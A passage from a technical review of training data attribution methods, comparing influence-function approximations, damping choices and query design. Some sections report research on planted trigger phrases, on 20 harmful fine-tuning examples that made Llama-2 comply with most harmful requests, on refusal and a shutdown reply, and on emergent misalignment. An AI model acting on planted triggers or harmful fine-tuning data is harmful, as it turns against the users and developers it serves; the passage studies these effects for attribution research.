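For facts, the share was at most 35% on the main corpus of openly licensed text and at most 26% on Wikipedia. This is still far above chance, since the sentences supporting one fact made up well under 1% of the candidates on average. K-FAC was the most consistent method. It had the best result on all four grammatical patterns and came close to TrackStar on facts.

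BM25 scored 100% at finding reflexives. The two alternatives in a reflexive query differ only in a word such as "himself" or "herself", so BM25 ranks sentences containing the correct word first. The filter for this property searched for reflexive words, so every such sentence counted as a hit. BM25 did about as well as the best influence method on question word order and worse on everything else.

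Many of the sentences that missed the target were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could support the same agreement between a subject and a later pronoun. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. These results are informative about what kind of text supports a behaviour, but most of the sentences are misses if the goal is to find the source of a fact.

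The reflexive results are a reason for caution in treating these hits as evidence of influence. In the models trained on 68 million tokens, the filtered model chose the correct reflexive more often than the full model (61.7% against 58.1%). The full model's correct answers on queries that the filtered model got wrong were therefore probably mostly luck, but the methods found sentences with reflexives more often at this size than at larger ones. They may have retrieved similar sentences whether or not the model had learned anything from them. Sindlinger and colleagues did find that K-FAC's precision was higher for queries the model had learned from the filtered sentences than for other queries, under nearly all the definitions of learning they tried. The gap was small for reflexives and question word order.

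The experiment also supplied an incorrect alternative to the correct sentence, which an ordinary user would not have. Without it, K-FAC did much worse on reflexives and on words such as "anymore", but nearly as well on the other two patterns and on facts.

The filters misclassified some sentences. In a check of 100 hand-labelled sentences per pattern, the filter for question word order found 62% of the relevant sentences, and 62% of the sentences it selected were relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one random seed and tried different settings only for K-FAC and EK-FAC. Their results support the claim that influential sentences tend to be relevant, but they can't show that the same patterns would appear in a second training run.

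### Removing a whole kind of data

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, repeated their experiment on five models with different starting weights. Each model had about 67 million weights and trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they combined hundreds of test pairs into one query and used EK-FAC to score every training sentence. They also tested whether removing highly ranked data changes the model.

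They set aside the sentences that contained the pattern and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained with the same starting weights and data order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test pairs more than removing the random ones, for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. The effect of removing influential sentences was specific to each pattern, since removing those for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on any other pattern by a median of 0.3.

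This is strong evidence for the view, because the same data would have been removed whatever the order of the 60,000 sentences. The removed sentences also shared parts of the relevant grammatical structure at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences, while their vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of the test sentences.

Two details limit the result. The largest losses were generally for patterns the models had not learned well, including one on which the full models were right only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. Dai and colleagues also tested each list by repeating the run that had produced it, so the method worked in five separate runs, but a list from one run might have less effect in another.

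In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) found that a kind of data can affect how fast a model learns something without determining whether it learns it. They studied induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. In Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights, they used influence functions to find the training samples that most affected these heads as they formed.

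Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. Removing up to 10% of the samples, chosen by influence, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating those samples sped it up. Random removals and duplications had little effect. But the heads eventually reached similar strength either way, and they also grew noticeably when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples during training. They concluded that the formation of these heads is a "collective property" of the training data. Repetitive text makes the heads form sooner, but removing it probably wouldn't prevent them from forming.

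### Using small models to study large ones

If broad patterns hold, they should also appear in models of different sizes. Developers already rely on this when they choose training data with a small model because using a large one would take too much compute.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten datasets and measured their losses on six tests. Models with 57 million weights used 1/175 as much compute as the largest models, but their losses generally rose and fell across the datasets in much the same way. On some tests this was true even when the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models' losses correlated poorly with those of the largest models on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

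Khaddaj and colleagues then tested attribution on image classifiers by computing TRAK scores from a small network and using them to predict the outputs of the largest one. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the small network was 1,000 times smaller. The images with the highest and lowest scores also overlapped across network sizes.

But an LDS of about 0.2 is low, and two sets of scores can share a broad pattern even if both miss most of what determines the outputs. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low values to weak estimation methods and training noise, and note that better methods might behave differently across scales. The language model experiment compared whole datasets, such as Wikipedia, which differ from each other far more than neighbouring documents in a ranking do.

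They also tested a limited range of model sizes. Their largest language model had 760 million weights, slightly fewer than the smaller model in Grosse and colleagues' shutdown example, where the larger model's top passages were very different from the smaller model's. Influence patterns that agree among models with under a billion weights may therefore change in larger ones.

### Why plausible examples are weak evidence

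People often judge a ranking by whether its top passages are about the same thing as the query. This doesn't show that the method works, because a search for similar text might return the same passages without using the model.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, with two image encoders, CLIP and DINO. The encoders ranked training images by their visual similarity to the generated image and used no information about the model that generated it. For a picture of skateboarding, every method put skateboarding scenes at the top. For a picture of a car, all but one mostly returned cars. Liu and colleagues concluded that agreement at the top of a ranking is not in itself evidence of faithful attribution.

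They also compared the methods by retraining. For each of 20 generated images, they removed at once the 2% of training images that a method ranked highest and trained a new model on the rest. They then regenerated the 20 images from the same starting noise and measured how much the images had changed. A score of 0.5 meant the changes were no more noticeable than after random removal, and 1 meant the two were perfectly distinguishable.

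On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, the encoders scored between 0.57 and 0.63, while Liu and colleagues' own influence method, TID, scored 0.84 and 0.89. The gap was much smaller on MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, where CLIP scored 0.70, DINO 0.73 and TID 0.78, and two established gradient-based methods scored 0.71 and 0.73. Visual similarity therefore gave some information about influence, and on MS-COCO it gave about as much as the older gradient methods.

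Part of the gap may come from the test, because the encoders often chose the same images for several queries and Liu and colleagues therefore removed fewer images in total for them. On ArtBench-10, they removed 21% of the training images for CLIP, 29% for TID and 33% for the random control. They also compared top results for only one query per dataset, which they present as an illustration. Still, a single case is enough to show that a method can return convincing examples without measuring influence.

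A pattern that appears in thousands of results can also come from the method. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model, 22% of K-FAC's top ten results for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to scaling every gradient to length 1. A simple model shows why. Suppose each word in a text contributes a gradient of length 1 in its own direction, and the query gradient points in the direction of one of those words. Without scaling, every text that contains the word scores 1. With scaling, a text of $k$ words scores

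$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},$$

so a four-word fragment scores 0.5 and a 25-word sentence scores 0.2. A reader could conclude that models learn facts mainly from datelines and headings when the method simply favours short texts.

All three influence methods in that experiment used this scaling, so comparing them could not reveal the bias. Comparing methods is more informative when they have different weaknesses. Dai and colleagues also normalised their scores, but they matched their random control for sentence length, so length alone can't explain the loss of accuracy in their experiment.

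The candidate set can also add bias. Patent claims were the largest component of Sindlinger and colleagues' openly licensed corpus, and each claim is a single, very long sentence. A pattern found in that corpus might not appear in one made of ordinary web pages.

### Groups of documents and the reasons behind a pattern

Researchers usually estimate how much a kind of data matters by adding up the scores of its documents. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* points out that the documents' actual effects need not add up, because additivity comes from the straight-line approximation behind influence functions. Suppose 50 documents state the same fact and any one of them is enough to teach it. Removing any single document changes nothing, so the 50 individual effects sum to zero, even though removing all 50 would erase the fact from the model.

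Even when adding is reasonable, the total can hide opposing effects within a group. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) makes this objection to standard group influence, which represents a group by the average of its members' effects. If half the documents of some kind push the model towards a behaviour and half push it away, the average makes that kind look irrelevant.

Finding a pattern also doesn't explain it. Matlin and colleagues warn that a text's topic, source, organisation and shared words with the query can all produce the same high score. A label such as "repetitive code" or "stories about machines" is therefore a hypothesis. Retraining without the documents can show that they matter, but it doesn't confirm the label. Dai and colleagues' experiment shows that their 60,000 sentences supported the grammatical patterns. To show that shared structure was the reason, they would also need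 to remove sentences chosen by structure alone and get a similar effect.

A study of toxic language shows how much the unit of analysis matters. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Matlin and colleagues, traced toxic outputs of a Pythia model with 160 million weights to its training documents. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

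The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common words found in both toxic and harmless text, and with isolated outlier words in harmless documents. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the influence on non-toxic queries and looked for dense clusters of high-scoring words. When they penalised those words, about 2% of the total, during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 while fluency stayed within normal limits. Words selected with the 160-million-weight model also worked for models with up to a billion weights trained on the same text. No one has tested whether the method would find the right words in a different corpus.

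## Do better Hessian approximations and tuned damping bring rankings together?

If rankings disagree because the approximations are poor, better curvature estimates and more carefully chosen damping should bring each ranking closer to the results of retraining and closer to the other rankings. Most experiments test only whether rankings move closer to the retraining results. There is less evidence on whether they move closer to each other, which matters more to a reader with two conflicting rankings.

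### Five curvature matrices on one small problem

Hong and colleagues ran the most controlled test, using networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian and compare approximations with it. They trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and used 179 others as queries. The networks had one, four or eight layers. The deepest had 16 units per layer and about 3,000 weights, so its Hessian had roughly ten million entries.

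They computed influence scores with five matrices: the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a block-diagonal version that sets all curvature between layers to zero, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For each setting they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained on each half with 50 seeds, for a total of 5,000 training runs. Averaging over the seeds removes most of the training noise from the LDS.

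They also measured how far each matrix was from the Hessian. They took the training gradients $v_i$, applied the approximate inverse $\hat H^{-1}$, and multiplied the result by the true Hessian. An exact inverse would return $v_i$, so they defined the error as

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\lVert H\hat H^{-1}v_i-v_i\rVert^2}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}.$$

The exact Hessian had the highest LDS, followed closely by the Gauss-Newton Hessian, then the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Matrices with less error generally scored higher at every training length, depth and width. Longer training brought the five closer together. Extra depth lowered the LDS of all five and widened the gaps, while width made little difference.

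This is good evidence that more accurate curvature makes influence scores better at predicting retraining, which wasn't guaranteed because neural networks violate the assumptions behind the formula. ASTRA's gains over EK-FAC in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* suggest the same for larger networks. The evidence that more accurate curvature brings rankings together is weaker, because two matrices with the same LDS can rank documents differently, and Hong and colleagues did not report how well their five rankings matched one another.

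### Where the error arises and where the damage arises

Hong and colleagues then split the gap between the Hessian and K-FAC into four steps and calculated each step's share of the added error and of the lost LDS. The table gives these shares, in percent, for the eight-layer network after 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs of training.

| Step | Error, 10 | LDS loss, 10 | Error, 100 | LDS loss, 100 | Error, 1,000 | LDS loss, 1,000 |
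|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 | 71.6 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

The negative entry means that EK-FAC did slightly better than the block-diagonal matrix after 10 epochs, an exception to the general order. The paper's text describes the 71.6 as percentage points of LDS, but each column sums to 100, so the figure is a share of the total loss. The shares don't show how large the loss was. After 1,000 epochs the five methods were close together, so the 47% in the last column is a large part of a small difference.

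Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC accounts for 41% to 60% of the error. The two methods share the same directions, so the extra error comes from K-FAC's inaccurate curvature values. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian adds almost no error by comparison, but after 10 epochs it caused most of the drop in LDS.

A Hessian approximation with a larger error can do less damage to a ranking, because the error measure penalises mistakes that don't affect the ranking. In the earlier example, the undamped scores are 1 for document A and 10 for document B. A matrix that halves both curvatures has an error of 1, but it only doubles both scores, so B still leads. A matrix that gets the first curvature right but puts the second at 0.2 instead of 0.01 has an average error of only 0.45 over the two documents' gradients, but it lowers B's score to 0.5, so A takes the lead.

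Something similar may have happened in the digits experiment. K-FAC's curvature values are wrong in many directions. These errors add up to a large total but may partly cancel when the LDS sums scores over half the training set. The Gauss-Newton Hessian leaves out curvature from the network's nonlinearity, some of which is negative. Hong and colleagues found that this omitted part made up a large share of the Hessian early in training and shrank sharply later. This fits the fall in the first step's share of the LDS loss from 72% to 5%, although they did not test the explanation directly.

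The 72% calls for some caution because it comes from a deep network trained for a short time, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty is largest in those conditions. The shares also depend on the order of the simplifications, so dropping the cross-layer curvature before switching to Gauss-Newton would have given each step a different share.

The figure may also not apply to other architectures. Hong and colleagues chose tanh, a smooth activation function, so that the Gauss-Newton Hessian would differ from the true one within each layer. In networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, the two matrices differ only between layers, so methods that ignore cross-layer curvature, such as EK-FAC, lose no further accuracy by starting from Gauss-Newton.

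Cross-layer curvature mattered more in deeper networks. With 100 epochs of training, setting it to zero caused 8.8% of the LDS loss in one-layer networks, 25% in four-layer networks and 26% in eight-layer networks. Theoretical work that Hong and colleagues cite gives some reason to expect this omission to matter less in language models, because the cross-layer part shrinks relative to the rest as the number of possible outputs grows. But that result covers linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation.

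### What the missing damping leaves open

Hong and colleagues used no damping. They argued that adding the same constant to five different matrices would distort each one differently and make the comparison unfair. Instead, they inverted only the eigenvalues larger than 0.0001 in absolute value and ignored the remaining directions.

Under this rule, a direction with curvature 0.00011 enters the score with a multiplier of about 9,100, while one with curvature 0.00009 is dropped. Since each matrix has its own eigenvalues, the rule may remove different directions from each. Hong and colleagues did not vary the cut-off and say that its effect is unknown. The cut-off could matter, because ASTRA's LDS kept rising as its developers lowered a similar threshold.

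Leaving out damping also makes it harder to apply the results to published pipelines, because damping reduces the effect of some of K-FAC's errors. Suppose the true curvature along a direction is 0.001 and K-FAC estimates it as 0.01. Without damping, the gradient along that direction is multiplied by 1,000 using the true curvature and by 100 using K-FAC's estimate. With damping of 0.1, the multipliers are 9.9 and 9.1. A pipeline with heavy damping should therefore gain less from more accurate curvature estimates in flat directions than the digits experiment suggests.

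### How closely rankings from different approximations agree

Sindlinger and colleagues compared rankings directly and did use damping. For their largest model, they scored 500,000 candidate sentences on 16 query pairs for each of their four grammatical patterns. They applied the same kind of curvature estimate in three ways:

- **Query batching**, which Grosse and colleagues introduced, keeps the training gradients whole and compresses the query gradients into a low-rank form.
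- **The sketched scheme** corrects each gradient for curvature at full size, then projects it to a short vector that can be stored.
- **The fused scheme** combines the correction and the projection in one step. It needs less computation, but it works only with K-FAC and damps K-FAC's two factors separately.

The table gives the Spearman correlations between the scores for sentences containing the pattern, with damping of 0.1.

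| Comparison | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC and K-FAC, same scheme | 0.97 or higher |
| Sketched and fused schemes | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| Query batching and either other scheme | 0.20 to 0.75 |

The step that produced most of the error on the digits data hardly changed the rankings here. Damping is one likely reason. Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled every gradient to length 1, which removes some differences in size between methods. But their comparison included no retrained models, so it can't show whether EK-FAC or K-FAC came closer to the true effects.

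The scheme for applying the curvature mattered much more than the eigenvalue correction. Query batching, the technique behind Grosse and colleagues' published lists, agreed least with the other two schemes, although they had reported that its compression causes only small errors. The other two both used random projection, so they may agree with each other partly because they share its errors. Without an exact reference, the comparison can't show which scheme is wrong. The ordinary correlations for query batching were 0.55 to 0.85, higher than its rank correlations, which suggests that the schemes agreed better on the extreme scores than on the order of the rest.

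Despite these low correlations, query batching found sentences with the right pattern nearly as often as the other schemes did, and its top-ten precision was at most 6 percentage points below that of the best scheme. Raising the damping from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the average precision of the other schemes by only 0.7 to 1.4 points, and the largest change for any one pattern was 3.6 points. Choices that reorder individual sentences can therefore have little effect on how many of the top ten have the right pattern.

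Grosse and colleagues had earlier compared three sets of scores with a fixed target, the proximal Bregman response function. In each of ten measurements, they computed this function for 500 training examples and correlated it with each set of scores. EK-FAC and LiSSA both came closer to it than gradient similarity did. Two sets of scores that follow the same target closely enough must also agree with each other, so better curvature approximations should bring rankings together when the target is the same. Grosse and colleagues fixed the damping in the target, and another damping value would have given a different target.

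*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) compares three estimators on OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They are EK-FAC, a diagonal-only version of EK-FAC that takes less compute, and gradients alone. All three agreed with BM25, the keyword search, more than unrelated rankings would, and better estimators agreed with it more, particularly near the top of the rankings. This is a form of convergence, but it has two possible explanations. The model may really learn most from text that shares words with the query, which better curvature may reveal. Or the better estimators may favor shared words more than the model does. BM25 uses no information from the model, so agreement with it can't show which explanation is right.

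### Methods can agree and still be wrong

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested four methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its fine-tuning examples. Two of the methods gave almost identical results, and both did badly. The researchers fine-tuned two open chat models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

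The four methods were gradient similarity, LiSSA, DataInf, and a comparison of the model's internal representations of the query and the training example, which doesn't use gradients. DataInf reduces the computation needed for the inversion by swapping the order of inverting and averaging.

In one task they mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones. In another they used training examples from several classes, such as five emotions, and expected a query's most influential examples to come from its own class. In a third they planted trigger phrases and looked for the examples with the same trigger. The table gives the percentage accuracy at identifying the most influential example for Llama-2-7B.

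| Task | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Three triggers | 32.7 | 37.0 | 52.0 | 100 |

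Across both models and all tasks, LiSSA came within one point of gradient similarity in 16 of the 18 such comparisons. A likely reason is that the damping was large compared with the curvature, or that LiSSA stopped before it reached the flat directions. Either would make its ranking close to the gradient-similarity ranking. If so, the agreement shows that LiSSA made little use of curvature and is not evidence that either ranking is correct.

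The harmful-data task is a fair test because the harmful examples clearly caused the harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left Llama-2-7B complying with 0.48% of harmful requests, and adding 20 harmful examples raised this to 90.48%. A method that ranks harmless examples above those 20 fails to identify the cause. The class tasks are less conclusive because a model need not learn about a sad sentence mainly from other sad sentences.

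Li and colleagues blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection was that influence functions measure changes in the weights, which need not match changes in behaviour. Better Hessian approximations would address only the approximation errors.

### Which layers to include

Another explanation for these poor results is the choice of layers. Researchers disagree about which layers carry the most useful information.

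Yeh and colleagues argued in 2022 for the first layers, including the word embeddings, which turn words into vectors. Their reason was a cancellation effect. Training examples can push a weight hard in opposite directions, so that the weight hardly moves overall. Each example then has a large gradient for that weight and gets a large influence score from it, although the weight's net change was close to zero. Yeh and colleagues measured cancellation in a layer $W$ by

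$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_z\lvert\nabla_W L(z)\rvert}{\lvert\Delta W\rvert},$$

where $\Delta W$ is the layer's net change, and recommended layers with low values.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found that this measure is an unreliable guide when users filter out many examples. They added noise to eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned four models, from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B. They computed influence separately for the embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the final classifier. For each set of scores, they removed the 30% of examples ranked most harmful, retrained, and measured test accuracy, with ten seeds per configuration. The middle attention layers generally gave the best scores.

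Layers can also disagree about the same example, so users need a rule for combining them. Influence functions normally add the layers' scores, so one layer with large values can outweigh the rest. Suppose one layer scores document X ten points above document Y, and two other layers score Y one point above X. The sum favours X by eight points, though most layers rank Y higher. Vitel and Chhabra tried adding ranks instead, and also tried a voting system in which each layer votes for the examples it ranks worst. Both often did better than the usual method. They also point out that the 2024 tests on Llama and Mistral used the default average over all layers, and suggest that choosing layers more carefully could improve such results.

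The published rankings follow neither recommendation fully. Chang and colleagues leave out the embedding layer that Yeh and colleagues favoured, and Grosse and colleagues leave out the attention layers that Vitel and Chhabra favoured. But the best layers for removing noisy examples from a fine-tuning set may not be the best for explaining a pretrained model's answer. A better Hessian doesn't settle which layers to include, because if a user leaves out the attention layers, even an exact inverse gives the effect of adjusting only the remaining layers.

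### Tuning the damping

Users can at least compare damping values on one scale. Wang and colleagues ran the largest study of the effects of changing them. They tested influence functions with three kinds of solver, along with TracIn, TRAK and LoGra, on a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2 (a two-class version of CIFAR-10), and GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. They varied one or two settings at a time, kept the others at their original defaults, and calculated the LDS from 50 retrained models.

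Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. For influence functions with the conjugate gradient solver, the LDS tripled between damping of 0.0001 and 0.01. Default damping also varies widely, with values of 0 for TRAK, 0.00001 for influence functions with an explicit inverse, 0.001 for LiSSA and LoGra, and 0.01 for conjugate gradient. A user who compares several methods at their default settings may therefore attribute to the methods differences in rankings that come from damping.

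The effect of projection size also depends on damping. Park and colleagues had noticed that TRAK's LDS sometimes fell when they projected gradients to more dimensions, which is strange because a larger projection keeps more information. Wang and colleagues traced this to too little damping. With 8,192 dimensions and little damping, TRAK did badly, but with well-chosen damping the larger projection did better than the smaller ones.

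These methods build their curvature matrix from the gradients of $n$ training examples, so the matrix has curvature in at most $n$ directions. If a dataset had 5,000 examples, a projection to 8,192 dimensions would leave at least 3,192 directions with zero curvature, and only damping would stop them from dominating the scores. Two researchers who use the same damping but different projection sizes can therefore get quite different rankings.

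Wang and colleagues warn that a setting that works well for one model and dataset may fail for another. Their main example is the choice of checkpoint, but their later experiments also test damping. They set it to the eigenvalue 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the curvature matrix's sorted eigenvalues, and none of the five choices worked well in every setting. Grosse and colleagues also set damping by a fixed rule based on the curvature, but Wang and colleagues did not test that rule.

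Some methods are less sensitive to damping. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, the results of two variants barely changed as damping varied. But that test started at a damping of 0.005, 50 times higher than the range in which conjugate gradient was so sensitive, and it covered a narrower range. Once damping exceeds most of the curvatures, raising it further changes the relative weight of the directions very little. Damping values are hard to compare across networks, though, because 0.01 can be heavy for one and light for another.

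### Choosing damping without retraining

Finding the best damping by retraining is impractical for a frontier language model, so Wang and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs only the model already trained. Let $\mu_i$ be the curvature along direction $i$, let $q_i$ be the query gradient's component in that direction, and define

$$t_k=\sum_i\frac{q_i^2\,\mu_i}{(\mu_i+\lambda)^k},\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}}.$$

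The user computes $\xi$ for several values of $\lambda$, averages it over test examples, and picks the $\lambda$ whose average is closest to 0.5.

The damped inverse multiplies direction $i$ by $1/(\mu_i+\lambda)$, and $\xi$ is a weighted average of these multipliers divided by their root mean square. It equals 1 when all the multipliers are the same. Heavy damping makes them nearly the same, and the ranking then approaches gradient similarity. $\xi$ falls towards 0 when a few flat directions have far larger multipliers than the rest. If directions with a quarter of the total weight shared one large multiplier and the others had almost none, $\xi$ would be 0.5. The rule is therefore meant to select damping at which flat directions affect the ranking but a few of them don't dominate it.

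The theory behind the rule is incomplete. Wang and colleagues proved that a version of the LDS rises with damping as long as another quantity exceeds $\xi$. Calculating that quantity requires retraining, so they replaced it with 0.5. In their experiments, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all worked. They also proved that, under some technical assumptions, this version of the LDS increases as damping rises from zero. So when influence estimates are judged against retraining on random subsets, at least a little damping usually helps.

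They tested the rule in six settings with logistic regression, fully connected networks, a ResNet-9 and a music-generating transformer. The damping chosen by the rule generally gave a good LDS, much better than no damping and often close to the best. The rule also worked for TRAK, although they had derived it for a different influence method. They acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on the LDS. They did not test the rule on a language model or check whether two methods that both use it produce more similar rankings.

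### A best value or a different question

Whether tuned damping should bring rankings together depends on what damping is for. If it is a numerical aid, it has a best value, the one whose scores come closest to the true effects. Wang and colleagues' results fit this reading, since the LDS often rose to a single peak and then fell as damping increased. If so, two careful users would each find a value near the peak, and their rankings should become more alike. Finding the peak is difficult in practice because it requires either many retrained models or a proxy such as $\xi$.

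If damping defines the target quantity, as Bae and colleagues argued, tuning it changes the target rather than improving the estimate. A higher LDS at 0.01 than at 0.0001 then shows only that the effect under the larger penalty is closer to the effect of retraining. That is a reason to prefer 0.01 for predicting retraining. A user who wants to know how the finished model would respond to a small adjustment still has to choose how small, and the LDS is no guide to that choice.

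SOURCE's account of damping partly reconciles the two readings, because it gives each training run its own value, roughly $1/(\eta K)$ for learning rate $\eta$ and $K$ steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, that is 0.01 after 1,000 steps and 0.0001 after 100,000 steps. At that learning rate, the two ends of the damping range that tripled the LDS would correspond to runs that differ a hundredfold in length. Each run would then have a correct damping value, which could be found without retraining.

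That value applies to training with a constant learning rate and plain gradient descent. Developers of large models usually change the learning rate during training and use optimisers that rescale each weight's updates, so a single value is at best a rough summary.

Grosse and colleagues did not base their damping rule on a retraining test or the training log. If damping is a numerical aid, nobody knows how far their rankings are from the best ones available, because finding out would require retraining their models. If damping instead defines the target, their rankings apply to one particular set of penalties.

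## How much do the query and the checkpoint change the answer?

A ranking for one query describes the causes of one output. Two outputs may have different causes, so their rankings can differ without either being wrong. It is risky to restate a ranking as a fact about the model. For example, "the model learned to refuse from these documents" is a claim about every prompt the model might refuse, but the evidence may be a handful of prompts and one checkpoint.

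In the two-document model, the query gradient (1, 1) gives A an undamped score of 1 and B a score of 10. A second query with gradient (1, 0.05) hardly depends on the second weight, and it gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.5. Each ranking is correct for its query. The influence formula is linear in the query gradient, so the scores for the two queries together are the sums, 2 for A and 10.5 for B. B leads because of its high score on the first query. A would lead only if the set had more than 18 queries of the second kind for each query of the first kind.

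A ranking for a set of queries can therefore change for two reasons. The user may have changed the mix of queries, which changes the target being estimated. Or the user may have drawn a different sample of the same kind of query, in which case the target is still the average over all queries of that kind and the difference is sampling error.

### Which prompts stand for refusal

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, faced both issues in studying why Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, refuses some requests. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They kept 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts, and used them to fit a linear formula that predicts how likely the model is to begin its reply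 with "I can't".

They then took 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they simulated a single gradient step and calculated how the formula's coefficients would change. An example got a positive score if the step pushed the coefficients further in their existing direction.

The coefficients depend on the prompts used to fit them, so the prompts act as the query. One set had 5,326 harmful prompts. A second had 3,986, half of which the model had refused and half of which it had answered. The rankings of the 200 examples from these two sets had a Spearman correlation of 0.862, and their top 50 lists shared 40 examples (a Jaccard overlap of 0.667). Two random lists of 50 would share 12 or 13 on average. The ranking from a third set, half harmful and half harmless prompts, agreed less with the other two,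 with correlations between 0.627 and 0.721.

The third set seems to agree less with the others mostly because it measures something different. Harmful prompts alone test why the model refuses some bad requests and answers others. Adding harmless prompts also tests what separates bad requests from ordinary ones. Consistent with this, the average scores of the two groups of training examples were 0.72 standard deviations apart with the mixed prompts, compared with 0.08 to 0.25 for the harmful-only sets.

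The 0.862 is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the second set appears to be the first with about 1,340 refused prompts left out. Three quarters of the larger set would then be in both, yet ten of the top 50 examples still changed. Habibi and colleagues also drew three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts, and the rankings were much less stable across them. The gap between the two groups of training examples ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so even its sign depended on the sample. All three samples were meant to measure the same thing, so these differences are sampling error.

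These figures describe a simplified stand-in for the model. The formula correctly predicted whether the model would refuse a new prompt only 64% to 70% of the time. On the mixed set, it was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. A single gradient step also leaves out the inverse Hessian. The correlations may not carry over to EK-FAC rankings of pretraining text, but they show that 2,000 prompts can be too few to support a claim about a behaviour as broad as refusal. Grosse and colleagues' list for the shutdown reply avoids this problem if the claim is only about that reply.

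### Asking about a concept

Using more prompts reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the quantity being measured matches the behaviour poorly. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that a query built from the loss on one completion favours training text that superficially resembles that completion, because the loss depends on the completion's exact words. No single string of words captures a behaviour such as flattery or giving harmful advice.

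They replace the loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. Let $a_\ell(x,\theta)$ be the model's internal activity at layer $\ell$ when it reads the test text $x$, and let $v$ be a direction in that activity that corresponds to a concept such as "evil". The score becomes

$$s_v(z)=\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a_\ell(x,\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Only the first factor is new. They computed the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC for both kinds of query.

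Their tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad. Then they ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil the replies were. The concept query gave the best control over this rating on all four datasets. (The paper's abstract is more cautious and describes its methods overall as comparable to classical influence functions.)

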